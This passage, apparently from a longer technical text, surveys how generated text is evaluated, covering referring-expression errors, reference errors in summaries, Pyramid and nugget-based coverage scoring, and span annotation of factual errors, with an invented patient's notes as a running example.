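Researchers defined success in this task unusually precisely, which makes failure easy to define too.

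### A description that fits one thing

Dale and Reiter (1994), in *Computational Interpretations of the Gricean Maxims in the Generation of Referring Expressions*, dealt with phrases like "the black dog", whose only purpose is to identify a physical object. They call the object the writer has in mind the target, r. The other objects the reader is currently attending to form the contrast set, C, and each of them is a distractor. Every object has properties, which are pairs of an attribute and a value, such as (colour, black). A set of properties L is a distinguishing description of r if it meets two conditions:

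1. Every property in L is true of r.
2. For every distractor in C, at least one property in L is false of it.

They add that the reader must know, or easily see, that both conditions hold. In an example they take from Douglas Appelt, a passenger tells a stranger on a bus to "get off one stop before I do". Exactly one stop fits the description, but the stranger cannot know which one it is.

The second condition depends on the contrast set as well as the words. "The head scan" identifies one scan in Mrs Lee's five-fact record, but it would be ambiguous in a hospital archive that holds four head scans.

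### Four containers on a kitchen table

Dale and Reiter's procedure for finding such a description, the incremental algorithm, became one of the best known in the field. Suppose a program has to tell a visiting nurse which container to pick up from a patient's table. The scene is invented:

| Object | Type | Colour | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | bottle | white | small |
| D1 | box | white | small |
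| D2 | bottle | brown | large |
| D3 | bottle | white | large |

The algorithm goes through the attributes in a fixed order, which developers choose to suit the subject. Here the order is type, colour, size. It keeps a property if that property rules out at least one remaining distractor, and stops when there are none left:

1. "Bottle" rules out D1, so the algorithm keeps it.
2. "White" rules out D2, so it keeps that too.
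3. "Small" rules out D3, and no distractors remain.

The result is "the small white bottle". "The small bottle" would have been enough, because D2 is large as well as brown. But the algorithm had already accepted "white" before it checked size, and it never removes a word it has accepted.

The full version also sets how specific each word should be. It starts with the everyday term, such as "dog", and switches to "chihuahua" only if the reader knows that word and it rules out more distractors.

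Dale had earlier proposed always finding the shortest description. That problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. If the target has 10 properties and the shortest description needs three, a simple search checks up to 175 combinations. With 50 properties and a description of five, it checks up to about 2.4 million. A modern computer can do that quickly, so computing time is now a much weaker argument against Dale's proposal. Dale and Reiter also argued that people don't produce the shortest description.

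### How a description fails

The scene on the table illustrates the main errors. "The white bottle" is an under-specification. It breaks the second condition because it also fits D3, so a nurse who reads it may pick up the wrong medicine. "The small white bottle" meets both conditions but includes an unnecessary property, which is over-specification. "The small brown bottle" breaks the first condition because it is false. This error is probably less dangerous than the ambiguous description, since the nurse will see that nothing on the table matches.

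Extra detail can also suggest something untrue. Reiter argued in 1990 that a description should contain no unnecessary parts, partly for this reason. If a room has only one table and someone says "sit by the brown wooden table", the listener may wonder why the colour and material matter. "Look at the pit bull" can sound like a warning where "look at the dog" would not.

The consequences could be worse in a medical note. Suppose Mrs Lee takes warfarin once a day, in the evening, and a nurse reads the instruction "stop the evening warfarin" in her notes. The description is accurate and fits only one dose, but the nurse could reasonably conclude that there is also a morning dose, and that it should continue.

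A correct description can also fail because the reader doesn't know the words. Dale and Reiter looked at a transcript of two people assembling garden furniture from written instructions. When the instructions mentioned "the lag screw", one of them often had to explain to the other that this meant the long screw.

### Unique but hard to find

Tables and dogs are easy cases because the reader can see all the candidates at once. Paraboni, van Deemter and Masthoff (2007), in *Generating Referring Expressions*, studied cases where the reader has to search for them. If only one street in Brighton has house numbers above 900, "number 968" identifies one house in the city, but it is useless to anyone who doesn't know which street that is.

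They describe two failures, using a university with two buildings, Watts and Cockcroft. The reader is standing in Watts.

The first error is "lack of orientation". A reader in the Watts building sees a mention of "room 140", but the university's only room 140 is in the Cockcroft building. Although the description fits only one room, the reader will expect it to be nearby and start looking in Watts.

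The second is a "dead end". Watts has a library in room 110 and Cockcroft has one in room 120, but both buildings have a room 120. "The library in room 120" fits only the Cockcroft library, but a reader in Watts will probably go to room 120 there and find no library. Even a reader who finds the Cockcroft library can't be sure it is the right one without checking that room 120 in Watts isn't also a library.

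Adding "in the Cockcroft building" prevents both failures, although those words are logically redundant. In one experiment by Paraboni and colleagues, people preferred the longer descriptions where the theory predicted they would. A second experiment suggested that the extra words made the target easier to find.

The problem first came up in work on references to parts of documents, but it could also occur in a chatbot's answer. If a model's summary of a 200-page contract refers the reader to "clause 31", and the only clause 31 is in an appendix, the reader will look in the main agreement and not find it.

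### Similar to people, but no faster

In 2007, researchers held the field's first shared task, a competition in which several teams work on the same problem with the same data. It used all 780 single-item descriptions from the TUNA corpus, a collection of descriptions that people wrote to pick out a piece of furniture or a person from a group. Given a target and its distractors (the other items in the group), each program had to choose which of the target's properties to mention.

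Two of the measures come straight from the theory. Uniqueness is the share of a program's descriptions that fit only the target, and minimality is the share that are also as short as possible. Others measure similarity to a human description. For a program's set of properties A and a person's set B, the Dice coefficient is

Dice = 2 × properties in both sets / (properties in A + properties in B)

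Suppose a person described the target on the kitchen table as "the small white bottle". "The small bottle" shares two properties with that description and scores 2 × 2 / (2 + 3), or 0.8. "The white bottle" also scores 0.8, although it could lead the nurse to the wrong medicine.

Belz and Gatt (2008), in *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Evaluation Measures for Referring Expression Generation*, tested whether programs with more human-like descriptions helped people find the target. They converted the output of 15 programs into words and ran two experiments, each with 30 people and 2,250 trials. Participants read a description and clicked on the picture it referred to. In the second experiment they read the description before the pictures appeared, which allowed Belz and Gatt to time reading and searching separately. Four of the programs show the pattern:

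| Program | Dice | Time to find the target | Wrong picture chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| IS-FBN | 0.77 | 2.19 seconds | 6.0% |
| DIT-DS | 0.75 | 1.86 seconds | 2.0% |
| TITCH-RS+ | 0.67 | 1.81 seconds | 1.3% |
| IS-FBS | 0.37 | 2.18 seconds | 7.3% |

IS-FBN had the most human-like descriptions of all 15 programs, but its readers were the slowest. Across all the programs, no similarity measure predicted better performance. In the only significant correlation, programs with higher NIST scores had slower readers. NIST measures overlap in word sequences and gives more weight to rare ones. Reiter and colleagues similarly found that BT-45's overlap with human texts did not predict better decisions.

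With 15 programs, a correlation has to exceed about 0.5 to be significant, so a moderate relationship could have gone unnoticed. Every program also scored 100% on uniqueness, meaning that none under-specified, so the experiments didn't test whether similarity scores would detect under-specification. Uniqueness isn't enough to prevent misidentification, since people still chose the wrong picture in 1% to 7% of trials in the second experiment, depending on the program.

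Asking people to rate the text may not work much better. In one evaluation on WebNLG, a collection of short texts that express facts from a database, human ratings did not distinguish the referring expressions of the best neural models from the originals, or from those of a simple rule-based program. Chen, Same and van Deemter (2024), in *Intrinsic Task-based Evaluation for Referring Expression Generation*, suggest that this could be because the evaluation relied only on ratings. A person can give a sentence a high score without working out who it is about.

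### Whether extra detail is an error

People often describe things in more detail than necessary, which is a good reason not to count every unnecessary word as a mistake. Dale and Reiter cite experiments in which people see a white bird, a black cup and a white cup. When asked to identify the bird, they generally say "the white bird", although "the bird" would be enough.

Speakers may include unnecessary details for several reasons. Eye-tracking by Thomas Pechmann showed that speakers start talking before they have looked at all the objects, so someone describing a white bird may say "white" to exclude a black cup before noticing that "bird" alone is enough. Naming both colour and type may also be a habit that usually works. Or the speaker may be trying to help, since colour is easy to spot. The psychologist Willem Levelt wrote that listeners form a picture of what they are looking for, so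 "a big red bird" is easier to find than "something red", even when nothing else in view is red.

Dale and Reiter concluded that programs need not remove all redundancy. Belz and Gatt's data provide only weak evidence that removing it does harm. Minimality had a correlation of 0.56 with the time people took to find the target, but this depends almost entirely on IS-FBS, the only program whose descriptions were always as short as possible. Leaving IS-FBS out of the published figures reduces the correlation to about 0.2.

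Extra detail is harder to justify when it doesn't help anyone search. For example, someone looking across a table can see that a screw is black, but not that it was made in Korea. Vision-language models, which handle both images and text, seem to have had trouble with this distinction. According to *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026), a 2025 evaluation had such models play reference games, in which one player describes an object and another picks it out. The models' descriptions tended to contain unnecessary information and often failed to identify the object uniquely.

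These two faults can easily occur together. If both white bottles are plastic and have screw caps, "the white plastic bottle with the screw cap on the kitchen table" identifies the intended one no better than "the white bottle" does. The length of a description is therefore a poor guide to its precision, and an evaluator should check separately whether it fits anything else.

*Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* also proposes a better way to judge the extra words, which is to record where listeners look and test which words help them find the target. Under-specification is an error whenever the reader needs to know which thing is meant. But over-specification seems to be an error only if it slows readers down or misleads them, which has to be tested with readers.

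### Names and pronouns in running text

Readers of longer texts also have to keep track of people from one sentence to the next. The GREC shared tasks, which began in 2008, tested whether programs could help them do this. The organisers took introductions from Wikipedia articles and removed the mentions of each article's subject. A program then filled each gap from a list of names, descriptions and pronouns, or left it empty.

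One score was how often a program chose the same type of expression as the original writer. The organisers also ran the finished texts through coreference resolvers, which are programs that work out which expressions refer to the same thing. They expected texts that were unclear to people to cause errors in the resolvers too.

Programs that summarised news produced many unclear references because most were extractive, meaning they chose sentences from the source and combined them with few changes. If a program copies a sentence containing "he" but leaves out the sentence that named the man, the pronoun loses its antecedent, the earlier expression it refers to.

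Friedrich, Valeeva and Palmer, in *LQVSumm*, annotated 1,935 such summaries by 44 systems from a 2011 competition. Each summary had about 100 words and covered ten news articles. They found these reference errors:

| Error | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| "The" with something not yet mentioned | "the girls", before the text has mentioned any girls | 958 |
| First mention without explanation | "Miller said", with nothing about who Miller is | 792 |
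| "A" or "an" with something already mentioned | "an Adam Air plane", for a plane the text has discussed | 430 |
| Pronoun with no possible antecedent | "He is charged with 191 counts of murder", after a sentence about 29 suspects | 361 |
| Later mention with an introduction | "Tony Taylor, 34, of Hampton, Va.", when Taylor has already appeared | 162 |
| Pronoun with a misleading antecedent | "Seventeen of them were arrested", after sentences about turtles | 27 |
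| Unexplained acronym | an abbreviation most American news readers wouldn't know | 11 |

(The people arrested were fishermen.) These errors made up nearly half of the 5,727 problems in the summaries. The rest were mostly faults such as repetition and sentences cut off in the middle.

One simple system copied the first 100 words of a single article. It had the fewest reference errors of the 44 systems, at 0.34 per summary compared with an average of 1.42. This fits the explanation that most of the errors came from taking sentences out of context.

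The counts are probably too low, because annotators evidently miss many reference errors. When two annotators checked the same 100 summaries, the first marked 115 reference errors and the second marked 74, with 63 in common.

Friedrich and colleagues also compared the errors with judges' ratings of the summaries' readability on a five-point scale. Summaries with more pronouns that lacked an antecedent tended to be rated lower, though the correlation was weak (−0.19). Unexplained first mentions had almost no relationship with the ratings. Judges may not have minded an unexplained "Miller", even though a reader could not have told whose statement it was.

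Kaspersson, Smith and colleagues (2012), in *This also affects the context*, used a shorter list of errors. They had people mark errors in summaries of 30 texts, each shortened to five lengths. An "erroneous" reference seems to refer to the wrong thing, and a "broken" reference refers to something no longer in the text. The third category, "absent cohesion or context", covers sentences that don't make sense where they stand. Broken references and absent cohesion or context were the most common errors.

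In *The Impact of Cohesion Errors in Extraction Based Summaries*, Rennes and Jönsson (2014) report 34 errors across four of these texts: 16 cases of absent context, 14 broken references and 4 erroneous pronouns.

Whether a reference is "broken" or "erroneous" depends on how readers interpret it. *Keeping an Eye on the Context* (Rennes, 2013) gives an example from a summary of an article about the economist Gary Becker. One sentence in the summary says people are becoming less willing to study. A later one begins "This has the effect" and says households buy more prepared meals. In the original article, "this" was a rise in salary, which the summary left out. Rennes classes the reference as broken, but a reader could connect "this" to the fall in willingness to study, and would then be misled rather than confused.

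The difference matters because misled readers, unlike puzzled ones, have no reason to go back to the source. To look for evidence of this difference, Rennes and Jönsson tracked the eyes of 23 students reading the four summaries. After adjusting for the size of each marked area, they found 6.1 fixations (moments when the eye rests on a spot) for pronouns with no antecedent, 2.3 for pronouns with a wrong one, and 1.3 for ordinary text. They concluded that readers did not always notice the wrong antecedents.

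That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Ten pronouns had no antecedent and only four had a wrong one. Dividing the unadjusted totals by these counts gives about 2.3 fixations for each pronoun with no antecedent and 3.4 for each with a wrong one, which reverses the order. The students also never had to say whom they thought each pronoun referred to, which would have been a more direct test.

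### Claims removed from their paragraph

A language model can confuse readers by using a name that appears only in its source, even if it writes the whole text and so doesn't lose antecedents by copying isolated sentences. If Mrs Lee's full record mentions a Dr Shah, a model might write "Dr Shah advised stopping it" in a note without explaining who Dr Shah is. Longer texts also add distractors, which are other people or things a phrase could refer to. "Her sister" is clear on the first page of a family history but may be ambiguous on the fifth, after a second sister has appeared.

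Claim-based scoring is a poor way to find these errors because, like extractive summarisation, it takes statements out of context, and somebody then has to work out what each one refers to. Gunjal and Durrett (2024) explain in *Molecular Facts* that long passages are hard to check, but very short claims may lack the context needed to interpret them. They propose checking "molecular" facts instead, which they judge by decontextuality (how well a claim can stand alone) and minimality (how little information is added to make it do so).

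These criteria are close to the old ones for descriptions. "He was born in 1936" is under-specified, and so is "Dick Hanley was born in 1936" if Wikipedia has articles on two people of that name. "Dick Hanley, the swimmer, was born in 1936" is probably enough. How much detail a claim needs depends on what the checker compares it with, just as the detail a description needs depends on its contrast set. "Mrs Lee's sister takes insulin" is clear to a checker with one patient's record, but not to one searching the web.

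Over-specification does more damage here than in conversation. If the rewriting model expands the claim to "Dick Hanley, the swimmer from Ohio, was born in 1936" and gets the state wrong, the whole claim fails because of a detail the original text didn't contain. Gunjal and Durrett compared several ways of rewriting claims and found that their molecular facts balanced keeping additions small with checking ambiguous cases accurately.

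But a good rewrite can also hide an error from the evaluation. If the rewriting model takes the sister's name from the record, the unclear "she" in the household text passes. The same can happen with any expression that only the source explains. For example, "Miller said" counts as supported once the model looks up who Miller is.

A more capable rewriting model makes this problem worse, because it can work out references that an ordinary reader could not. The GREC organisers' idea of using resolvers as stand-ins for people has the same problem, since a resolver that is much better than the intended readers will resolve references that confuse them.

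To find misleading pronouns, Friedrich and colleagues' annotators compared what each summary seemed to say with the source articles and with human-written summaries. An automatic checker could do something similar in two separate passes. In the first, a model would see only the finished text and state whom or what each expression refers to, or answer "can't tell". In the second, it would see the source and state what the writer meant. "Can't tell" in the first pass would indicate an under-specified expression, and a disagreement between the passes would indicate a misleading one.

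The first pass would still involve some guesswork about what readers know. If the household text also mentioned that Mrs Lee's sister has type 1 diabetes, a model would very likely connect the insulin to the sister and report no problem. A doctor would probably make the same connection, but a relative who knows little about diabetes might not. Developers could reduce the guesswork by asking a few of the intended readers the same question, "Who takes insulin?"

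## Scoring coverage: the Pyramid method, nuggets and recall

A fact-checker that starts from the finished text can't find what the text left out. To measure coverage, also called recall, someone must first list what the text should contain. Researchers who compared summarisation and question-answering programs faced this problem in the early 2000s.

One human text is a poor list of the facts a text should include, because people choose different facts. *The Pyramid Method* (Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown, 2007) cites research from 1961 in which even the same person picked different sentences at different times.

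### Four clinicians and five facts

The Pyramid method, which Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau published in 2004, uses the differences between writers to measure importance. It has five steps:

1. Several people summarise the same source.
2. An annotator looks for information that the summaries share, even if the wording differs. Each piece is a summary content unit. Clauses with information from only one summary become units too.
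3. Each unit gets a weight, which is the number of summaries that contain it.
4. An annotator finds the units in a new summary and adds up their weights. Anything that no human writer included has a weight of zero.
5. The evaluator divides this total by the highest total possible for a summary with the same number of units.

In one example, six people summarised news about an industrial espionage case. All six mentioned that a manager called Lopez left General Motors for Volkswagen, so that unit has a weight of 6, even though one wrote about his "hiring" and another about his "recruitment". Three dated the move to March 1993, so the date has a weight of 3.

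Suppose four clinicians each write a note from Mrs Lee's record. All four mention the warfarin (F1) and the fall (F2), three mention the scan (F3), three mention the antibiotic (F4), and one mentions the sister's insulin (F5). The weights are 4, 4, 3, 3 and 1.

A program then writes a note containing F2 to F5. Its total is 4 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 11. The best note with four units would contain F1 to F4 and total 14, so the program scores 11/14, or 0.79. Its claim precision is 1, because everything in the note is true.

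Nenkova and Passonneau's original score has a weakness with shorter notes, so Nenkova and colleagues also defined a modified score. It divides by the highest possible total for a summary with as many units as the average human summary. The clinicians' notes average 3.75 units, which rounds to 4.

| Facts in the note | Original score | Modified score | Claim precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 to F4 (the good note) | 14/14 = 1 | 14/14 = 1 | 1 |
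| F1, F2, F4, F5 (no scan) | 12/14 = 0.86 | 12/14 = 0.86 | 1 |
| F2 to F5 (no warfarin) | 11/14 = 0.79 | 11/14 = 0.79 | 1 |
| F2 to F4 (no warfarin or insulin) | 10/11 = 0.91 | 10/14 = 0.71 | 1 |
| F1 only | 4/4 = 1 | 4/14 = 0.29 | 1 |

Under the original score, a program can get full marks by mentioning only the warfarin, so the score is closer to a measure of precision and is poor at detecting omissions. The modified score fixes this, although the sister's insulin still earns a point. In a 2005 competition for summarisation programs, the modified score also distinguished between the programs better and was less sensitive to annotators' mistakes.

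Both scores penalize the missing warfarin more than the missing scan, unlike the precision and recall that Duboue and McKeown used for celebrity biographies. But the difference is only 0.07. A unit's weight can't exceed the number of writers, so with four clinicians, the most dangerous omission counts at most four times as much as the most trivial one in the pyramid. The weights measure how many writers mention a fact rather than how much harm its omission would do.

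### How many writers are enough

To find out how many human summaries a pyramid needs, Nenkova and colleagues collected ten for each of three sets of news articles. They scored each summary against pyramids built from different numbers of the others. When the pyramid was built from a single summary, one summary's score ranged from about 0.3 to nearly 0.8, depending on who had written the one in the pyramid.

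Scoring against one human text put the worse summary ahead in 8% of comparisons between clearly different summaries, while scoring against four almost never did. Nenkova and colleagues recommended using four or five.

Simone Teufel and Hans van Halteren, who used a method similar to the Pyramid method, concluded that an evaluation needs 20 to 30 reference summaries. Their result is compatible with Nenkova and colleagues' figure of four or five because the two groups used different standards. Teufel and van Halteren wanted almost the same ranking of summaries every time, while Nenkova and colleagues treated any two scores less than 0.06 apart as a tie. Four or five reference summaries are probably enough to tell a good program from a bad one, but not to rank several good ones.

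Van Halteren and Teufel had also collected 50 summaries of a single text, and found that additional summaries kept introducing new facts. Human writers therefore seem to agree on a core of important facts but not on which others to include. Medical experts showed a similar pattern when they rated clinical actions.

The weights also treat all the writers as equally good. Suppose Mrs Lee's full record mentions a penicillin allergy and only one of the four clinicians notices it. The allergy gets a weight of 1, the same as the sister's insulin, because counting writers doesn't distinguish a careful clinician from one who likes irrelevant details.

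Finding the units in a new summary is easier than agreeing on what to include. In the 2005 competition, untrained volunteers did this under time pressure, using pyramids of 88 to 171 units. Agreement between pairs of volunteers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.49 to 0.68. Even so, two volunteers' scores for the same summary differed by only about 0.06 on average.

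### Vital facts about Christopher Reeve

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations run by the US standards agency NIST, took a less laborious approach. Its organisers wanted to score answers to questions such as "Who is Colin Powell?", which have no single correct answer. Voorhees's *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* describes a pilot with 25 questions and eight sets of answers.

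For each question, an assessor read all the programs' answers and a definition by the person who wrote the question, then listed "information nuggets". A nugget is a fact that an assessor can mark as present in or absent from an answer. The assessor then labeled as vital the nuggets that a good answer must include. Later papers call the others "okay".

For "Who is Christopher Reeve?", the vital nuggets were his acting, his accident, and his treatment. His autobiography and two kinds of activism were not vital. One program's answer mentioned his acting, the accident, and one kind of activism, so it had two of the three vital nuggets.

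Voorhees wanted to measure precision too, but assessors found it unworkable to count all the facts in an answer. Her example is a fragment saying that Reeve "stars on Sunday in ABC's remake" of *Rear Window*, which could contain one fact or several. She used length as a substitute and allowed each answer 100 characters for every nugget it contained, vital or not:

recall = vital nuggets in the answer / all vital nuggets

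precision = 1 if the answer is within its allowance, otherwise allowance / length

F = 26 × precision × recall / (25 × precision + recall)

The numbers 25 and 26 come from a decision, which Voorhees calls arbitrary, to treat recall as five times as important as precision. The answer about Reeve had an allowance of 300 characters. Its F would be about 0.68 if it stayed within that limit and about 0.64 if it used 1,000 characters for the same three nuggets, so padding lowers the score very little.

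Two assessors judged each question separately. Their scores differed, but their rankings of the eight sets of answers matched except for two sets that were almost tied. TREC used definition questions in its main 2003 evaluation, alongside questions with one short answer or a list of answers, according to NIST's *Proceedings*.

The vital label works better than the Pyramid weights for Mrs Lee's sister. If an assessor marks F1 to F4 as vital and F5 as okay, the note with F2 to F5 has a recall of 3/4, and removing the insulin doesn't change it. But the label depends on one assessor's opinion, and every vital fact counts the same.

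Drawing nuggets mainly from the programs' own answers also causes problems. Nenkova and colleagues point out that a fact's appearance in such an answer is no evidence that the fact is important. When measuring omissions, the more serious risk is that every program misses the same fact, which then gets onto the list only if the assessor or the question's writer thought of it.

### From content units to atomic claims

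Factuality benchmarks took their basic unit from this work. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) describes its atomic facts as "similar to summarization content units" and cites Nenkova and Passonneau's 2004 paper.

An evaluator using the Pyramid method takes units from human texts and looks for them in the program's text. FActScore reverses this by taking its units from the program's text. This makes the evaluation much easier to set up, since nobody has to write a reference text for each prompt.

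FActScore also can't weight facts as the Pyramid method does, because a Pyramid weight is the number of human writers who included a piece of content, and FActScore has no such writers to count. Min and colleagues assume that every atomic fact is equally important, and *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps that assumption.

Min and colleagues illustrate what precision misses with a biography of Mary I of England that explains how she lost her place in the line of succession but not how she regained it and became queen. They left recall for future work and recommended reporting the score together with the average number of facts in the model's answers and how often the model declines to answer.

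Those figures would show that a model writes short biographies, but not whether it leaves out the important parts. F1@K doesn't account for importance either.

### One reference and equal weights

To make coverage cheaper to measure, Ori Shapira and colleagues simplified the Pyramid method in 2019 so that it could work with one human summary and untrained workers. With only one summary, every unit has a weight of 1, so this version also lost the weighting.

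In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) followed this approach to build a benchmark called RoSE. They wrote all the units themselves, from human summaries of news articles and chat conversations, and paid crowd workers to look for the units in summaries by 28 systems. A summary's basic score is the share of the units it contains. The workers' agreement was 0.75 on Krippendorff's alpha. Liu's team spent more than 150 hours on the project, not counting the crowd workers' time.

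RoSE also provides the best evidence for using a list. Liu and colleagues asked workers to rate, from 1 to 5, how well summaries by 12 systems covered the important information in the article. Without seeing the article, other workers rated how much they liked the summaries. Across the systems, the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.93. The coverage ratings also correlated with summary length (0.88) but hardly at all with the unit scores (−0.09). Without a list, the workers seem to have rated their general impression of the text.

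The lists also depend on the quality of the reference summaries they are drawn from. In a smaller comparison, workers rated the human reference summaries lowest (2.94) and those by GPT-3, then a leading language model, highest (3.76), but GPT-3 came last on unit scores. A preference for longer summaries probably explains some of this, but a reference that readers dislike may also be a poor guide to what matters, in which case matching it exactly is weak evidence of a good summary.

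*QAPyramid* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) tries to solve a different problem: nobody can define a unit precisely. Liu and colleagues had admitted that a practical definition of an atomic fact may be impossible. *QAPyramid* uses grammar to define its units. For each verb in the reference summary, a worker writes questions, such as who did it, to what and when, together with the answers. Other workers then check which answers a new summary contains.

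This gives credit for partly correct statements. If the reference mentions that a British firm developed a vaccine, and the summary mentions only that the vaccine took 30 years to develop, the summary gets the point for what was developed but not for who developed it. In 21% of cases, a summary contained some but not all of the answers for a verb.

Zhang and colleagues collected 8,652 question-answer pairs for 500 news summaries, paying workers about $10 an hour. They tested ten systems on 50 of the articles. Agreement on whether an answer was present was 0.74, about the same as for RoSE, and the method did not need experts to write the units.

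The questions would help with the note that joins Mrs Lee's fall to the antibiotic. The good note answers four questions about "started": who started something, what she started, when, and why. The joined note answers only the first two, so it loses a point for omitting the chest infection. The score records an omission rather than a misleading sentence, but it still shows where the note goes wrong.

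Splitting by grammar also gives facts unintended weights, because a sentence with more parts yields more questions. "Takes warfarin" yields only two, who takes something and what she takes, while the sentence about the antibiotic yields four. If every question-answer pair counts equally, the antibiotic gets twice the weight of the warfarin.

The Pyramid score is similarly sensitive. If an annotator splits F4 into the antibiotic and the chest infection, each with a weight of 3, the note without warfarin gets 14 out of a possible 17, and its score rises from 0.79 to 0.82 without any change to the text. Liu and colleagues argue that such choices should not bias comparisons, because every system faces the same list. That is reasonable for ranking systems, but less reassuring if a hospital wants to accept only notes that score above 0.8.

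### Letting a model write the list

TREC brought nuggets back in 2024 to evaluate retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model searches a collection of documents and writes an answer from what it finds. The test used 301 real Bing queries and limited answers to 400 words.

Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, describe AutoNuggetizer, which gives the assessor's job to a language model, originally GPT-4o. The model reads the relevant documents, building a list of up to 30 nuggets as it goes. It labels each one vital or okay, and the program keeps the top 20. The model then marks each nugget as fully supported, partly supported or not supported by each answer. The main score, strict vital recall, is

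vital nuggets fully supported by the answer / all vital nuggets

NIST's assessors needed about 2.5 hours to write the nuggets for one query, so 301 queries would take roughly 750 hours. Correcting a model's draft instead took about an hour per query.

To check the automatic scores, assessors judged 45 sets of answers on 56 queries by hand. For 36 queries they edited nuggets drafted by the model, and for 20 they wrote their own. Pradeep and colleagues compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair and 0 if they agree on half.

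For whole systems, the fully automatic ranking had a tau of 0.89 with the ranking based on edited nuggets, so about 94% of pairs of systems were in the same order. Its tau with the ranking based on nuggets that people wrote from scratch was 0.73, partly because that comparison used fewer queries. Pradeep and colleagues suggest that people who start from a model's draft may also stay close to it, which would inflate the first figure.

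The agreement is much weaker for individual queries. With edited nuggets, the average tau for a single query was 0.49, so about a quarter of pairs were in the wrong order. Averaging over many queries cancels out errors that remain in the scores for a single query, and Pradeep and colleagues call the automatic method inadequate for finding faults in individual answers. This seriously limits its use for clinical notes, because a doctor reads one note at a time.

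When people wrote the nuggets and the model did only the matching, the average for a single query rose to 0.66. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern with QAPyramid. The correlation with human scores for individual summaries was 0.63 when people wrote the questions and GPT-4o looked for the answers, but 0.55 when a model also wrote the questions. Both results suggest that people should write the nuggets or questions and leave the checking to a model, at least with models from 2024.

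The model and the assessors disagreed in two consistent ways. The model labelled 66% to 70% of its nuggets vital, compared with about 60% for people on the same queries. It was also stricter about matching. Using the same edited nuggets, assessors marked 36% as fully supported and 7% as partly supported, while the model marked 27% and 19%. Partly supported nuggets get no credit under the strict score, so the model's scores tend to be lower even when it ranks systems in a similar order. Pradeep and colleagues think their prompt may be responsible.

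Models can also list the same information twice. *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues, 2024) includes the nugget list for a query about African rulers and the slave trade. One vital nugget is that the rulers waged wars to capture slaves, and another is that they captured slaves "from raids and wars". An answer that leaves out the wars could lose two points for one omission.

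The model writing the list may also omit the same facts as the model under test, which is harder to detect. If both leave out the warfarin, the note still gets full marks. TREC's 2025 evaluation used four models from three companies to create the nuggets, according to *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026). This resembles the Pyramid method's use of several writers and should reduce the risk. But models trained on much of the same text are less independent than four clinicians, so they could still all omit the same fact.

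### Importance weights return

*Beyond Precision* (2026) restores the weighting that FActScore dropped. Its method collects reference facts from outside sources, weights each one by relevance and salience, and measures how many of them an answer contains. Models generally did much better on precision than on recall, and covered the most important facts more reliably than the full set.

That second result is encouraging because it suggests that many of the missing facts are minor. But this depends on who decides which facts are important. The Pyramid weights came from what people had written, while a salience score is a direct judgement about each fact. The reference facts also come from outside sources, and *Beyond Precision* names the quality of those sources as a limitation. There is no encyclopaedia article to supply reference facts for a patient's record.

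*Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) makes the more basic criticism that precision and recall both treat an answer as a flat list of separate facts, so they can't represent the order or grouping that a faithful answer needs. Even with weights or a check on the order of events, the answer is still scored as a list. The paper instead proposes GAMUT, a benchmark that uses structured scoring guides.

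The criticism applies to the Pyramid method too, as a new version of Mrs Lee's note shows:

> Mrs Lee, who takes warfarin and has a chest infection, fell on Monday. A head scan on Tuesday was normal. On Wednesday she started an antibiotic for the infection.

The note contains F1 to F4, so it scores 14 out of 14, and its claim precision is also 1. But putting the infection in the first sentence still suggests that it caused the fall.

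## Marking and classifying errors in the text

In span annotation, people read a text, mark the exact words that are wrong and give each marked span a category, instead of checking the text against a list of facts. The older categories come from programs that generated text in separate stages, which a language model doesn't have.

### One wrong sentence, two explanations

In *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, Thomson and Reiter (2020) give a basketball example. Suppose Lou Williams had 14 points and 1 rebound in a game, and Solomon Hill had 30 points and 6 rebounds, but a computer-written report states that Williams had 30 points and 6 rebounds. The program may have selected Hill's figures and attached the wrong name, or selected Williams and copied the wrong numbers.

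In a staged program, a developer could settle the question by looking at what the document planner passed on, but a neural network has no such record. Adarsa Sivaprasad, Barkavi Sundararajan and David Howcroft explain in RetroEval's *Proceedings of the 1st Symposium on Natural Language Generation Evaluations* (2026) that neural systems leave the old stages implicit and spread the decisions across learned representations. If "aggregation error" means a fault in the aggregation module, a language model can't have one because it has no such module.

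But the term can also describe the text. A note that omits the warfarin has the wrong facts for its reader, whatever kind of program wrote it. Thomson and Reiter treated the Williams sentence this way. They told annotators to choose the marking with the fewest mistakes, so the sentence counts as having one wrong name rather than two wrong numbers. This rule keeps the counts consistent without any claim about what went wrong inside the program.

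Developers can no longer tell which module to repair from a category that describes only the text. For language models this is probably a small loss, because developers mostly change a model's behaviour through instructions and examples, which also concern the text. Asgari and colleagues, for example, eliminated major omissions in their test notes by giving GPT-4 explicit instructions, although nobody knew how the model had been choosing facts.

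Some current systems again have separate stages. Sivaprasad and colleagues compare the search step in retrieval-augmented generation to content selection, the prompt to a mixture of planning and word choice, and the language model to the realiser. If the search didn't retrieve Mrs Lee's list of medicines, a developer can see that in the search results and call it a content selection failure in the original sense. The comparison is conceptual, and they haven't tested whether it helps anyone find faults.

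### Twenty-one basketball stories

Thomson and Reiter tested their method on 21 stories, seven from each of three neural systems, with an average length of 289 words. Annotators marked anything untrue of the real game, using six categories: wrong number, wrong name, wrong word, context error, not checkable, and other. The sentence that seemed to put Isaiah Thomas on the wrong team is a context error.

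Finding annotators was difficult. Eighteen crowd workers tried a qualifying task that required finding at least 70% of the known errors in a story. Ten made no effort, four failed, and one passed but didn't continue. The remaining three marked all 21 stories and were each paid $8 per story. With fees, the three annotations cost about $30 per story, and a researcher spent another half an hour per story combining them.

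They found 418 errors, about 20 per story:

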